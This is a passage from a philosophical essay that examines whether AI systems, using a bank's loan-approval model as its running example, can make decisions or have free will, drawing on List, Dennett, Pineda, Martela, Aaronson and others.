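Besides closure, Farnsworth requires an agent with free will to have more than one option that it could really carry out, and a way of choosing among them that is not merely random. He sketches a machine for making this choice. One part uses a model of the agent and its surroundings to work out the possible responses, a second predicts the future each response would lead to, and a third picks the best future according to a goal that the agent generates itself. He distinguishes agents by how many levels of goals they have. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has one level, because it cannot adjust the settings that control its search. Someone who wants to drink a whole bottle of whisky, thinks of the consequences and resists the desire has at least two, which Farnsworth counts as "deep" free will. He thinks that most or all vertebrates probably have it.

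Farnsworth's account undermines the idea that living things decide instead of calculating, because his agents decide by calculating. He says that the computing involved would not be very demanding for an artificial computer. In his view, today's robots fall short because they cannot construct themselves, and he leaves open the possibility that synthetic robots will one day be able to. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think that no algorithm could make decisions, even in a robot. The biological critics therefore agree that today's machines don't decide, but they disagree about why. Evidence that programs can choose well would count against Roli and colleagues but not against Farnsworth.

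Farnsworth's own position has an odd consequence. Suppose engineers put the bank's model, together with the machinery for prediction and choice that he describes, into two robots, one assembled in a factory and one that gathers ore, makes its own parts and builds its own successors. Both robots would refuse the same applicants for the same reasons, but on his view only the second could have free will. Farnsworth has a reason for caring about construction. Galen Strawson argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, because nobody made themselves, and self-construction looks like a partial answer. But even a bacterium doesn't fully make itself, because it starts life as part of a parent cell, with its machinery already built and its genetic program copied. Farnsworth also concedes that an agent's highest goal, even a person's, always comes from chance, natural selection or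 design and never from the agent.

### Judgement and calculation

The contrast between judgement and calculation is older than these biological arguments. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, published a book about it in 1976. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book on a Social Science Research Council site, Weizenbaum regarded deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. His "choosing" is closer to what Melnikova and Surov call a decision, and his "deciding" to what they call computation.

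Weizenbaum thought that artificial intelligence might be possible, but that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. This is a conclusion about what we should allow, so a bank could accept it and keep a model away from loan applications while still believing that the model was able to choose. Many people would also object to a human loan officer who lacked compassion, but their objection would not be that he never decides anything.

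*Algorithms Don't Have A Future* (Stader, 2024) traces Weizenbaum's contrast to the philosopher Hannah Arendt's essay on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked documents about the Vietnam War. Arendt complained that the officials who ran the war had put percentages on risks and returns as if a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia, and had calculated when they should have judged. Because those officials were human, the contrast separates two ways of reaching a verdict, and a further argument is needed to show that machines are capable of only one of them.

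Stader, a philosopher in Berlin, offers such an argument. He thinks calculation cannot replace judgement, as many fear it is doing, because an algorithm has no purpose or meaning until human judgement gives it one. Someone could describe everything that goes on inside a traffic light and still not know what a traffic light is. Applying a rule also takes judgement. A football referee applying the handball rule has to decide whether a particular movement was deliberate. If a bank has a rule about two missed payments, someone has to decide whether a payment counts as missed when it arrived a day late because the bank's website was down. Stader extends the point to neural networks, which include language models. People label the examples or specify what earns a reward. Even when a network sorts unlabelled data by itself, people choose the data and decide what to do with the results.

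Stader is surely right that "refuse" is only a string of letters until the bank treats it as a verdict, but the same is true when the officer writes it. If she wrote "refuse" on an application to a bank where she did not work, nobody would be refused a loan. Stader also stresses that people judge against a background of inherited assumptions that they cannot make fully explicit. If a person can judge while relying on meanings that come from others, a program's reliance on such meanings is not enough to show that it does not judge.

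Stader also relies on two other differences: human language is ambiguous, and people live in time, with a past and an open future. Ambiguity seems less important than it once did. His example is a recipe that calls for a dash of salt, which a cook understands but an automatic cake machine needs as an exact instruction. A language model accepts "a dash of salt" as written, and the bank's model can take in an applicant's rambling explanation of a late payment. The two sides disagree about whether the model interprets that explanation or merely calculates. Living in time may matter more, because an officer can come to think that the bank's purpose in lending is mistaken and judge later cases differently, whereas the bank's model keeps its parameters until somebody retrains it. However, this limitation comes from how people run such models, not from calculation in general.

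### Pineda's indeterminate computer

Luis Pineda, a computer scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, argues in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (2020) that computers lack indeterminacy. If the engine that produces decisions is deterministic, he writes, the decisions are predetermined and decision making is an illusion. His standard case is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised model of a computer, which can carry out any algorithm. Each Turing machine computes a function, which gives at most one value for each input, so the algorithm only makes explicit a value that was already settled.

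In Pineda's view, adding random numbers does not help. Pseudo-random numbers are predetermined, and numbers from a truly unpredictable source outside the machine are a hidden extra input. With that input included, the machine still computes a function. He therefore proposes that computers work with relations, which can link one input to several values. To evaluate a relation, the machine picks one of the values at random. He measures a relation's indeterminacy by its entropy, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values for each input, averaged over the inputs. Suppose one kind of application leads only to "refuse", while another can lead to "approve", "refuse", "defer" or "ask for documents". The logarithms are 0 and 2, so the entropy is 1 bit. A function has only one value for each input, so its entropy is zero.

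Pineda and his colleagues built a memory for handwritten digits on this principle. For each digit, the system stored many examples on top of one another in a single table, and then had to recognise new ones. It recognised digits poorly when the entropy was very low, well when it was moderate, and less well again when it was very high. This is a useful finding about memory, since overlapping examples help the system recognise new ones, but it is not evidence about freedom. The researchers ran the experiment as a simulation on an ordinary processor, so if the random numbers came from a seed in the usual way, then by Pineda's own standard everything the system did was predetermined.

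Pineda's objection to random input also seems to apply to his own proposal. If a random number from outside is only a hidden input, we can treat the random pick among the values as a hidden input too. Pineda avoids this by adopting a convention that the machine computes a relation and not a function, but a convention about how to describe a machine cannot make it free. He also doesn't argue for the premise that a predetermined decision is an illusion. A compatibilist would say that the officer really does weigh the application carefully, and that this weighing affects the outcome, even if the past had already fixed what the outcome would be.

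### Whether computation creates anything new

These critics all suspect that computing only brings out what somebody has already put in. Pineda says this about algorithms in general, and Jaeger says that the correlations a language model finds are already coded in its data. Melnikova and Surov, who distinguish creative from computational intelligence, think that computation copies information and that only an open choice adds to it. Their suspicion is provably correct in one sense.

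The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string of symbols, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed computer. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short program can print them. If a program *p* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, then

K(*y*) ≤ K(*p*, *x*) + *c*.

The shortest description of the output *y* is at most a constant *c* longer than the shortest description of the program *p* and input *x* together. This is because adding the instruction "run this program on this input" to the shortest description of *p* and *x* gives a description of *y*. The constant *c* is the length of that instruction, which is the same for every program and input. So a deterministic computation can add at most a fixed amount of information, as measured by the length of the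 shortest description.

But a mathematical proof also adds nothing by this measure. A short program can list all the possible derivations from a set of axioms, shortest first, and stop when it reaches one that ends in a particular theorem. If the theorem is provable, the program will eventually find a proof. That proof therefore has a description no longer than the axioms and the theorem together, plus a constant, even if mathematicians have looked for one for centuries. The whole difficulty for anyone who wants the proof is the search, and the measure leaves out how long that takes, which could easily be more than the age of the universe.

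Random noise, however, adds a great deal of new information. Fewer than one in a thousand of all strings a million bits long have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. A million coin tosses will thus almost certainly add about a million bits. If the bank fitted its photon chip and used it to pick letters with equal probability, the machine would produce more new information per page than any novelist, but the text would be gibberish. Melnikova and Surov's estimate of the new information that the cortex generates has the same weakness, since it would count noise at the synapses in the same way as ideas.

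The bound does not separate people from machines either. If the officer's brain is deterministic, the same inequality applies to her verdicts, with her brain and experience in place of the program and its input. If it is not, only randomness can take her verdicts beyond the bound, and nobody thinks that randomness alone makes her creative. A critic can reply that "new" should mean new in significance, not in bits. Roli and colleagues have this sense in mind, but the theorem then gives their argument no support.

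Programs have produced things that are new by ordinary standards for decades. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP, written by William McCune, proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1930s. The proof was new even though every step followed from the axioms. Roli and colleagues, however, use mathematics as an example of discovery that is not algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's conjecture to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and they say that such insights are neither deduction nor induction. EQP's proof shows that an algorithmic search can settle a question that had resisted human insight, though it does not show that Wiles was carrying out an algorithm.

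EQP also shows that novelty has little to do with agency. Hardly anyone would say that it chose to prove the conjecture, or that it could have decided to work on something else. An officer who refuses her hundredth applicant on familiar grounds produces nothing new, but most people would still say that she has made a decision. A program that solves open problems is therefore evidence against the claim that algorithms can only return what their designers foresaw, but whether a program can solve such problems is not evidence either way about whether it is the subject of a decision.

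A fair test of the claim about affordances would need new objects, because the coconut example has been in print since 2022 and a language model may have learned it. Experimenters could make unfamiliar objects, give people and programs the same practical problems to solve with them, and have judges rate the solutions without knowing where they came from. If programs did as well as people, Roli and colleagues would have to give up the claim that only organisms can exploit new affordances. They could still say that nothing matters to a program, because that claim rests on how the program came to exist and what keeps it going, which this experiment would not test.

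## The view that a deterministic program can choose freely

Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thought that people arguing about free will often go wrong by demanding powers that nobody could have. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he asked instead which kinds of free will are "worth wanting". People want to be able to notice what is going on, weigh their options and act for their own reasons, and a deterministic creature could do all of this. They do not need to break the laws of nature or to have created their own characters. List, whose account of AI builds on Dennett's work, adds that a judge who required either could never hold anyone responsible.

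Dennett also rejected the idea that a thing made of mindless parts cannot be free. He wrote in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a tiny mindless robot. If cells can make up a free person, we can't infer that a program is unfree just because it runs on logic gates. This removes an objection but doesn't show that any program is free. Mushrooms are also made of cells and aren't free, so freedom must depend on how the parts work together.

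Dennett gave different answers to the question of whether a free agent needs alternatives. In 1984 he used the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church demanded that he retract his criticism. Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if his convictions left him no alternative. Later, with Christopher Taylor, Dennett defended a broad sense of "possible". When we ask whether a man who missed his bus could have caught it, we consider situations slightly different from the real one, rather than one in which every atom is in exactly the same place, and in some of them he catches the bus. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, remarks that this may seem ad hoc. The difficulty is presumably in saying how different the situations may be.

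John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought that useful robots would need free will and that designers would have to build it in. In 1969, he and Patrick Hayes defined what a machine "can" do in a world of deterministic machines wired together. To apply their definition, we imagine cutting the machine's output wires and sending our own signals down them. If some sequence of signals would bring about a result, the machine can bring it about, even though its program will send different signals. The bank would approve the loan if the model sent the word "approve", so in this sense the model can approve it. However, by this definition, a program that prints "refuse" for every applicant can also approve the loan.

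McCarthy later proposed a stricter account, which he called simple deterministic free will. An agent has it if it works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then takes the action whose consequences it prefers. Every step may be deterministic. A language model that writes out the case for and against an applicant before making a recommendation arguably meets this condition, but a program that always prints "refuse" does not. McCarthy thought that free will came in degrees, and that a robot would have more of it if it also knew that it had choices. Such a robot could conclude that it should have asked for more documents, and ask for them next time.

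### List's three conditions

According to List, anything with free will must meet three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, meaning it acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action it could take. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. He thinks these conditions, perhaps after some refinement, are also enough for free will.

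For List, a belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to achieve or a ranking of such states. Whether language models have either is disputed. Emily Bender and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which merely produce statistically fitting text, and a model that gives inconsistent answers to different users hardly seems to have stable beliefs. List replies, using an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, that even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, it could produce states that work like beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual "neurons" in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time. Whether the bank's model has beliefs about applicants is therefore largely an empirical question. If it refuses a woman when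 the form lists her income first but approves her when the same form lists it last, no belief about her explains the difference.

List argues that explaining an action by beliefs and desires already assumes that the agent had alternatives. A political scientist who explains someone's vote assumes that the voter faced several parties, compared them and picked one based on her preferences. People also tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. The applicant wants to know why the model refused her instead of approving her, and an answer about currents in microchips would be useless to her.

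Causal control depends on two conditionals. In List's example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons does not make the difference in this sense, because he would also have raised his arm if that state had been slightly different. In the loan case, the model controls its refusal if both conditionals hold for its representation of the applicant as a bad risk.

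To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. His test for free will is therefore whether we have good explanatory reasons to think the system meets the conditions.

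It is less clear how good the reasons must be. In a draft of December 2024, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a choosing agent, which sounds stricter than the "good explanatory reasons" of August 2025. But the later version is still fairly demanding. List does not attribute free will to a chess computer, although it compares the legal moves and plays whichever one scores best. We can also describe it as a device that follows a rule from each position on the board to exactly one next position, and this description works equally well, may be simpler, and doesn't mention choice. (He adds in a note that if we need the scores to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice.) He thinks the language of choice is often indispensable for describing people, and he would draw the same conclusion about an AI system too complex to describe in any other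 practicable way.

This makes the verdict depend on what we currently know. Suppose the bank's model passes the test today, and next year researchers publish a short, accurate account of its mechanism that mentions no goals. List can say the model never had free will and the earlier evidence was misleading, since he regards explanation only as an indicator. But neuroscientists might produce a similar account of the loan officer. List accepts this risk, and says scientific developments could force us to give up both his view and our ordinary way of explaining what people do.

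If the model does pass, List would ascribe free will to the whole system making the choices rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we ascribe it to a person rather than to her brain. The system need not be active all the time. A language model does nothing until somebody prompts it, and List compares this to an animal whose agency is dormant while it hibernates. He also thinks that corporations arguably meet the conditions, because economists explain what firms do by their goals and options. The bank may therefore be a free agent, and we could say that it refused the applicant, whatever we say about the model.

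### A Minecraft agent and an imaginary drone

List leaves open whether any present system has free will. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) goes further and applies the conditions to two agents built on language models. One is Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft. Its program prompts a language model to suggest the next task, based on what the character is carrying and what is nearby. The model writes code for the task, the game runs it, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt. Voyager stores working code in a library for later use. It can progress from collecting wood to making a wooden pickaxe, mining stone and eventually making iron tools, without a person specifying each task.

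Martela considers an agent that sets itself tasks, turns them into plans and revises the plans when they fail. He concludes that we cannot understand this behaviour without assuming free will. His principle, which he explained in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, is that something has free will if, watching it from outside, we must assume that it makes free choices in order to understand it.

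Voyager is a reasonable candidate for an intentional agent. Someone who assumes that its goal is to get better tools, and knows that it has a stone pickaxe, can predict that it will look for iron. Working this out from billions of parameters would be practically impossible. But Minecraft guides could also explain the behaviour. The internet is full of guides that recommend wood, then stone, then iron, and a model trained on them would tend to suggest the usual next step whether or not it had a goal. Researchers could test the two explanations by changing the game, such as by making stone tools break immediately. If Voyager kept making them, the guides would be the better explanation, but if it found another route to iron, that would support the explanation that it has a goal.

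Martela's other case, Spitenik, is a fictional killer drone. According to Aalto University, he gives it the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. If readers agree that a drone that picks its own targets and tactics would meet List's conditions, but refuse to say that it would have free will, they have a reason to doubt the conditions. But an invented case can't show that any real drone meets them. The test compares explanations of a system's behaviour, and Spitenik has no behaviour beyond what Martela has written and no inner workings to examine for a simpler explanation.

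The evidence for a general claim about AI is therefore thin. According to the university, Martela says his case studies apply broadly to current agents that use language models, but The Debrief notes that he examined only these two. He also suggests that moral responsibility may shift from developers to the agents, though he accepts that free will alone is not enough for it. Melnikova and Surov fear this shift because they think it would let people escape responsibility for their machines.

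Martela calls the free will he finds "functional" and contrasts it with a "physical" kind. ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* explains that physical free will would mean escaping physical determinism, which humans cannot do either. List agrees with much of Martela's approach but objects to the terms, because "functional" may suggest something less than real free will. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for it to fall short of.

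### Choosing at temperature zero

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) was an earlier attempt to test language models directly. Porter set the temperature to zero, so that the program always took the highest-scoring word and the same prompt produced the same answer. He gave the models moral dilemmas and altered the circumstances, for example by adding a personal relationship or social pressure. His definition of free will, which comes from Dennett and emphasises responding to reasons, has four parts: weighing options against one's values, keeping decisions consistent with those values, adjusting them in response to new information, and noticing and resolving inconsistencies. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices when he introduced new information or they identified inconsistencies, and concludes that they showed features of moral agency and a degree of free will.

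Fixing the temperature was sensible because any changed answer then had to come from the changed prompt and not from a random draw. But a changed answer is weak evidence that a model responds to reasons. Porter says that his hypothesis would fail if the models' decisions stayed the same when the context shifted, so a model would do well if its answers matched whatever the user seemed to want, or if it reacted to irrelevant details. People who give up a sound moral judgment under social pressure are usually showing weakness. A better test would check that the bank's model changes its recommendation when told that the missed payments were the bank's own error, but not when told the applicant's favourite colour.

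One of the criteria, cognitive dissonance, also goes beyond what the experiment can measure. Porter defines it as psychological discomfort at one's own inconsistency and says that language models can experience it, although elsewhere he describes them as lacking consciousness. A model's text can show that it detected and corrected a contradiction, but not that it found the contradiction uncomfortable.

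Porter's models could produce only one answer to each prompt. Porter does not see this as a problem, because he follows Dennett in not requiring that a free agent could have done otherwise in any metaphysical sense. List does require alternatives, so he has to explain how a deterministic system could have them.

### How one physical future can leave several actions open

Compatibilists who keep the ability to do otherwise usually deny that the past or the laws of nature are fixed in the way their opponents assume. *No easy compatibilism* points out that many philosophers think this gives up too much. List denies neither assumption. He also rejects the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise" and a newer reading based on general dispositions. A pianist may be generally able to play a Beethoven sonata but unable to play it at an audition because she freezes. List thinks free will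 requires that the other action be possible for the agent then and there.

Determinism means that only one future is physically possible. List's opponents infer from this, without noticing the step, that only one course of action is possible for the agent. List replies that the inference mixes two levels of description. Physics describes the world in complete detail, but a theory of agency describes it in terms of what people believe, want and can do, and many different arrangements of atoms can realise the same state of an agent.

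One example is a world with six physical states. State 1 always leads to state 3, state 2 always leads to state 5, and the other states never change. A theory of agency groups 1 and 2 into a single state A, 3 and 4 into B, and 5 and 6 into C.

| Physical state | Next physical state | Agent-level state | Next agent-level state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | A | B |
| 2 | 5 | A | C |
| 3 | 3 | B | B |
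| 4 | 4 | B | B |
| 5 | 5 | C | C |
| 6 | 6 | C | C |

List defines determinism in terms of histories, which are paths through possible states over time. A world is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some time also agree at all later times. The physical world in the table is deterministic because its histories start in different states and none of them branches. But at the agent level, the histories "A then B" and "A then C" start in the same state and then diverge. Both B and C are therefore possible from A, even though every physical state has exactly one successor.

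The bank's model fits this pattern. State 1 is the model with the application and the seed 3, and state 2 is the same model and application with the seed 5. State 1 leads to "refuse" and state 2 to "approve". A description of the model as an agent would include what it represents about the applicant and which way it leans, but not the seed, because the seed is neither a belief nor a goal. Under this description, the model is in state A in both cases, "has read the application and leans towards approval", and from there it can either refuse or approve.

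At temperature zero the seed no longer matters, so any openness must come from something else the agent-level description leaves out. Two applications might give the same facts in slightly different words and lead to different recommendations. If the description includes only that the model knows about two missed payments, both recommendations are possible from that state.

### Whether the openness is only ignorance

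Melnikova and Surov could reply that this is only classical uncertainty, as with the ball in the box. The description "a closed box with a ball" fits both state 1, where the ball is black, and state 2, where it is white, but only because it omits the colour. A description that omits the seed seems to leave more than one outcome possible for the same reason.

List answers that the right level of description does not depend on what anyone knows. When we ask what an agent can do, we should use our best theory of agency, which refers to beliefs, options and goals because they explain behaviour better than atoms do. Someone who knew the position of every atom in the loan officer's brain would still need to know her reasons to understand why she refused. By contrast, once we know that the ball is black, the description that omitted its colour is no longer useful. List compares agent-level possibilities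 to beliefs and intentions, which most of us regard as real even though they do not appear in physics either.

This shows that leaving out detail is not always a sign of ignorance, but it doesn't show that the outcome is open. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, points out that List's view requires agent-level states to be distinct from physical states. If they are not, physical determinism is already determinism about the agent. Even if they are, the physical state still determines the agent-level one. Suppose that the world is in state 1. The laws then lead to state 3, and anything in state 3 is in B. If neither state 1 nor the laws are up to the agent, it is hard to see how B could be. This is the Consequence Argument again, and describing the agent more coarsely doesn't block it. *Compatibilist libertarianism*, a critique of List, states in its full title that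 his position "talks past" the traditional problem and leaves determinism a worry.

The bank's model raises a further difficulty under List's own conditions. It refused with the seed 3 and would have approved with the seed 5, although its view of the applicant was the same. So the seed, not the model's view of the applicant, explains why it refused instead of approving. By List's two conditionals, the seed made the difference, and the model lacked causal control over the alternative that the seed allowed. If the model had given "refuse" a probability of 0.999, its view of the applicant would have controlled the outcome almost completely, but approval would have been possible with only one seed in a thousand. In general, the more firmly an agent's reasons control what it does, the less room they leave for an alternative of this kind.

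List might answer by pointing to his own habits. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink, so his friends can predict his order, but he still faces a choice each time. (Prediction matters more to the physicist Seth Lloyd, who connects the sense of freedom with a system's inability to foresee its own decisions.) List's answer seems right as a description of ordinary life, but it uses "possible" in a different sense. Wine is possible because it is on the menu and nothing would stop him from ordering it if he wanted it, whereas C was possible in the table because the same agent-level state sometimes led to it. If List's tastes are part of his agent-level state and always lead to a soft drink, his history doesn't branch, and he could not have done otherwise in the sense that the levels were supposed to provide. List acknowledges that psychological determinism is a separate challenge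 from physical determinism.

### Whether a decision needs an open outcome

By Melnikova and Surov's standard, the openness that List describes is still classical, and a language model with a seed resolves nothing objectively open. Under premise 5 of their argument, settling an outcome is a decision only if the outcome was objectively open. If that premise is true, List's levels do not show that the model makes decisions. A compatibilist does better to reject the premise, which can be done without relying on the levels.

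In 1969 Harry Frankfurt devised a kind of case that challenges the idea that a decision requires open alternatives. Suppose that a neuroscientist who wants a loan applicant refused has secretly put a device in the loan officer's brain. If she is about to approve the loan, the device will make her refuse it. She considers the application, finds it too risky and refuses without the device acting. She would have refused either way, yet she seems to have decided to refuse. Melnikova and Surov could reply that something else was open, namely whether she would refuse by herself or the device would make her. The case therefore shows that the result of a decision need not be open, but not that a decision could occur with nothing open at all.

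If physicists established beyond doubt that pilot-wave theory is correct and every event is fixed in advance, premise 5 would imply that nobody has ever decided anything. But banks would still need to distinguish an officer who refuses a loan after studying the application from one who ticks the wrong box by accident, and "decided" would still be the obvious word for what the first officer did. Melnikova and Surov can insist that the word would be mistaken, but they supported premise 5 by appealing to the ordinary use of "decide", as in the example of the stone, and here ordinary use seems likely to count against them.

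The worry behind the premise still has some force. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), a preprint mainly about an unsolved problem in computer science, grants that List's criteria help settle when we may attribute conduct to a system, but asks whether the act itself contributes the selection or merely transmits one that earlier causes had already fixed. A deterministic officer only transmits in this sense. But she differs from a telephone line, which delivers the same message it received. She receives bank statements and produces a verdict that nobody else had reached, and if she had weighed them differently, the verdict would have been different. A compatibilist can reasonably say that selecting consists in producing a verdict this way.

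Premise 5 is therefore better understood as a proposal about how to use the word "decision" than as something physics or ordinary language has established. Someone may adopt it because she values objective openness, but it gives a compatibilist no independent reason to deny that the bank's model decides. Rejecting it doesn't show that the model decides, because the model may still lack stable beliefs, goals or control.

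Surveys of the public could help settle what people mean by such words, but existing ones don't clearly support either side. Astobiza (2024) studied whether people believe that machines have minds and free will, and List summarises the public's view of free will in AI as broadly negative. That view may have little to do with determinism. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List from Sharif University, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. However, List cites a paper by Carstensen and colleagues (2025) whose title states that dualists and physicalists agree that free will is incompatible with determinism.

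To test premise 5, a survey could hold consciousness constant and ask about decisions instead of free will. Participants would read about two loan officers who study the same application equally carefully, and would be told that the laws of nature fixed one officer's verdict but left the other's open. They would then be asked which of the two had made a decision. If most answered "both", ordinary usage would count against the premise. If most chose only the officer whose verdict was open, Melnikova and Surov would have much better support for it than the stone provides.

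## Copying, prediction and self-prediction as tests of freedom

Some physicists and computer scientists prefer to ask how well anyone could predict what an agent will do, a question that experiments might one day settle. The bank can predict its model perfectly by running a copy with the same seed. Nobody knows whether a sufficiently advanced machine could do the same for the loan officer. Those who think predictability matters for freedom disagree about what it implies for computers.

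### Chance with known odds

Aaronson (2013), a computer scientist, splits free will into two parts in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. The "will" part is that a choice is really one's own. He leaves this outside science, because a sceptic could always insist that God or an impersonating demon actually made the choice. He replaces the "free" part with the question of whether any machine allowed by the laws of nature could learn enough about a person, without destroying her, to predict her choices. He doesn't claim that unpredictability is the same as free will, but he tends to see it as a necessary condition for it.

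A prediction in Aaronson's sense can consist of probabilities. Physicists can't say when a radioactive nucleus will decay, but they know the odds precisely, and he thinks it would be perverse to call the nucleus free for that reason. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from nuclear decays. If somebody replaced the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation and changed nothing else, he doubts that anyone would seriously say the robot had lost its free will. Melnikova and Surov are committed to saying something close to that, as the bank's photon chip showed. Aaronson agrees with them that quantum events are not determined in advance, and regards this as about as well established as evolution, but he doesn't think it helps to make a system free.

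According to a familiar argument, an event is either determined by what came before or random, and neither kind is free. Aaronson proposes a third possibility, Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight and can't be given definite probabilities. Almost everyone would agree on the odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now, but there are no agreed odds that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years. The difference matters to programmers. A bug that appears only when the random number generator returns 3456 will rarely cause trouble, but nobody knows how likely a user is to type 3456, so a bug that appears when the user types it might cause trouble every day.

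Some defenders of probability theory deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. They say we can find a person's probability for anything, even that there is life on Mars, by seeing which bets she accepts. Aaronson replies that this assumes a rational person will always take one side of a bet, and that two rational people can start with different probabilities. This seems right, but it shows only that people may not agree on the odds. Their disagreement could still come from ignorance that a better-informed observer wouldn't share. Aaronson needs an uncertainty that no observer could remove, and he looks for it in quantum theory.

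### Why programs can be copied and brains perhaps cannot

A program is a string of bits, and reading the bits doesn't change them. Anyone with access to the bank's model can therefore copy it and, even without the seed, calculate the exact odds of each recommendation. Aaronson sees no practical difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of her, since both would respond to every situation as she would. He also thinks a program able to converse like a human would look "crude and automaton-like" to someone who could read, trace and copy its code.

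Whether a mind can be copied also matters to his ethics. If engineers could run a human mind as a program, he would regard deleting one of several copies as property damage at worst, because someone could restore it from a backup. He would regard deleting the last copy as murder, because it would destroy an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. If nobody can copy a biological brain, every death destroys such a store.

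The no-cloning theorem might explain why nobody can. According to the theorem, no physical process can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof relies on quantum processes being linear, which means that a machine turns a superposition of states into the same superposition of its outputs for those states. Suppose a machine copies the definite states of a qubit correctly, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. If we feed it an equal superposition of 0 and 1, linearity implies that the output has an amplitude of 0.707 for each of 00 and 11. Two copies of the superposition would instead have an amplitude of 0.5 for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. If we measured the machine's two output qubits, they would always agree, whereas two copies of the superposition would disagree half the time. So a machine that copies 0 and 1 cannot also copy their superpositions.

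Measuring the original first doesn't help, because a measurement yields only one bit and destroys the rest. But somebody who knows how a state was prepared can prepare another. The no-cloning theorem therefore rules out copying only for unknown states, and Aaronson has to explain why anything in a brain should be in a state that nobody could have known.

### Freebits

Aaronson's answer is the "freebit", a qubit whose most complete description still includes Knightian uncertainty. He suggests that such qubits might date back to the beginning of the universe, because no known law fixes the universe's initial state or assigns probabilities to it.

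Few qubits would qualify as freebits, because a freebit must have no large, measurable object anywhere in its history. Suppose that physicists notice an unexplained drift in the polarisation of a beam of light. They might suspect freebits, but then find that the beam comes from a drifting laser in the next room. They could have measured the laser beforehand without disturbing it and predicted the drift in the beam. Aaronson considers the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, as a possible source of freebits. He admits that it can't fully account for them. The hot early universe that emitted the radiation may itself have been a large, measurable object, and a person shielded from the radiation in a deep mine would presumably lose her freedom while she was there.

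The proposal also depends on several claims about brains being true. A tiny disturbance must be able to grow until it changes what a person does. For example, a single photon might shift a few molecules near a sodium channel, a pore that helps determine whether a neuron fires, and that neuron's firing might affect many others. Aaronson says it matters a lot whether this takes seconds, hours or days, and that nobody knows. The photon must also have no other large effects, or a predictor could measure those and infer the photon's effect on the brain. Finally, a copy that left out these microscopic details must fail to predict the person accurately. The proposal does not require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain computes and stores information classically.

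Existing experiments don't settle whether brains are predictable in Aaronson's sense. Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds in advance and with about 60% accuracy. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed whether a user would press G or H next, using only their earlier presses, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time. He says his proposal would be refuted if the probabilities of a brain's behaviour turned out to be as predictable as those of a computer with a random number generator. He presents the proposal as a sensible, testable conjecture, but remains sceptical of it.

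He also uses freebits to give an unusual reply to the Consequence Argument. He accepts that nobody can now affect whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone, but suggests that a choice made today might help settle the past state of a photon, provided that nothing ever recorded that state. He adds rules to prevent loops in which an event undermines its own cause. However, he says that when a photon's past state and a later choice are correlated, we call the choice the cause purely by convention. A convention about which event to call the cause can hardly make the choice up to the person, so his reply doesn't seem to defeat the Consequence Argument.

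It is also unclear why freebits should make only living things unpredictable. Aaronson notes that the microwave background causes a few percent of the static on old television sets. If its photons carried freebits, the bank could connect an aerial to its model and use the static to choose words, and no one could calculate the exact odds of a refusal. Aaronson could still deny that the model was free, since he treats unpredictability as necessary for freedom but not sufficient. But he would then need some other difference between the loan officer and the model with the aerial.

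### A program that does the opposite

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, agrees with Aaronson that quantum randomness adds nothing to freedom. He argues that people feel free because a decider cannot in general know what it will decide until it has worked through the decision. This explanation requires no unusual physics and also applies to deterministic machines.

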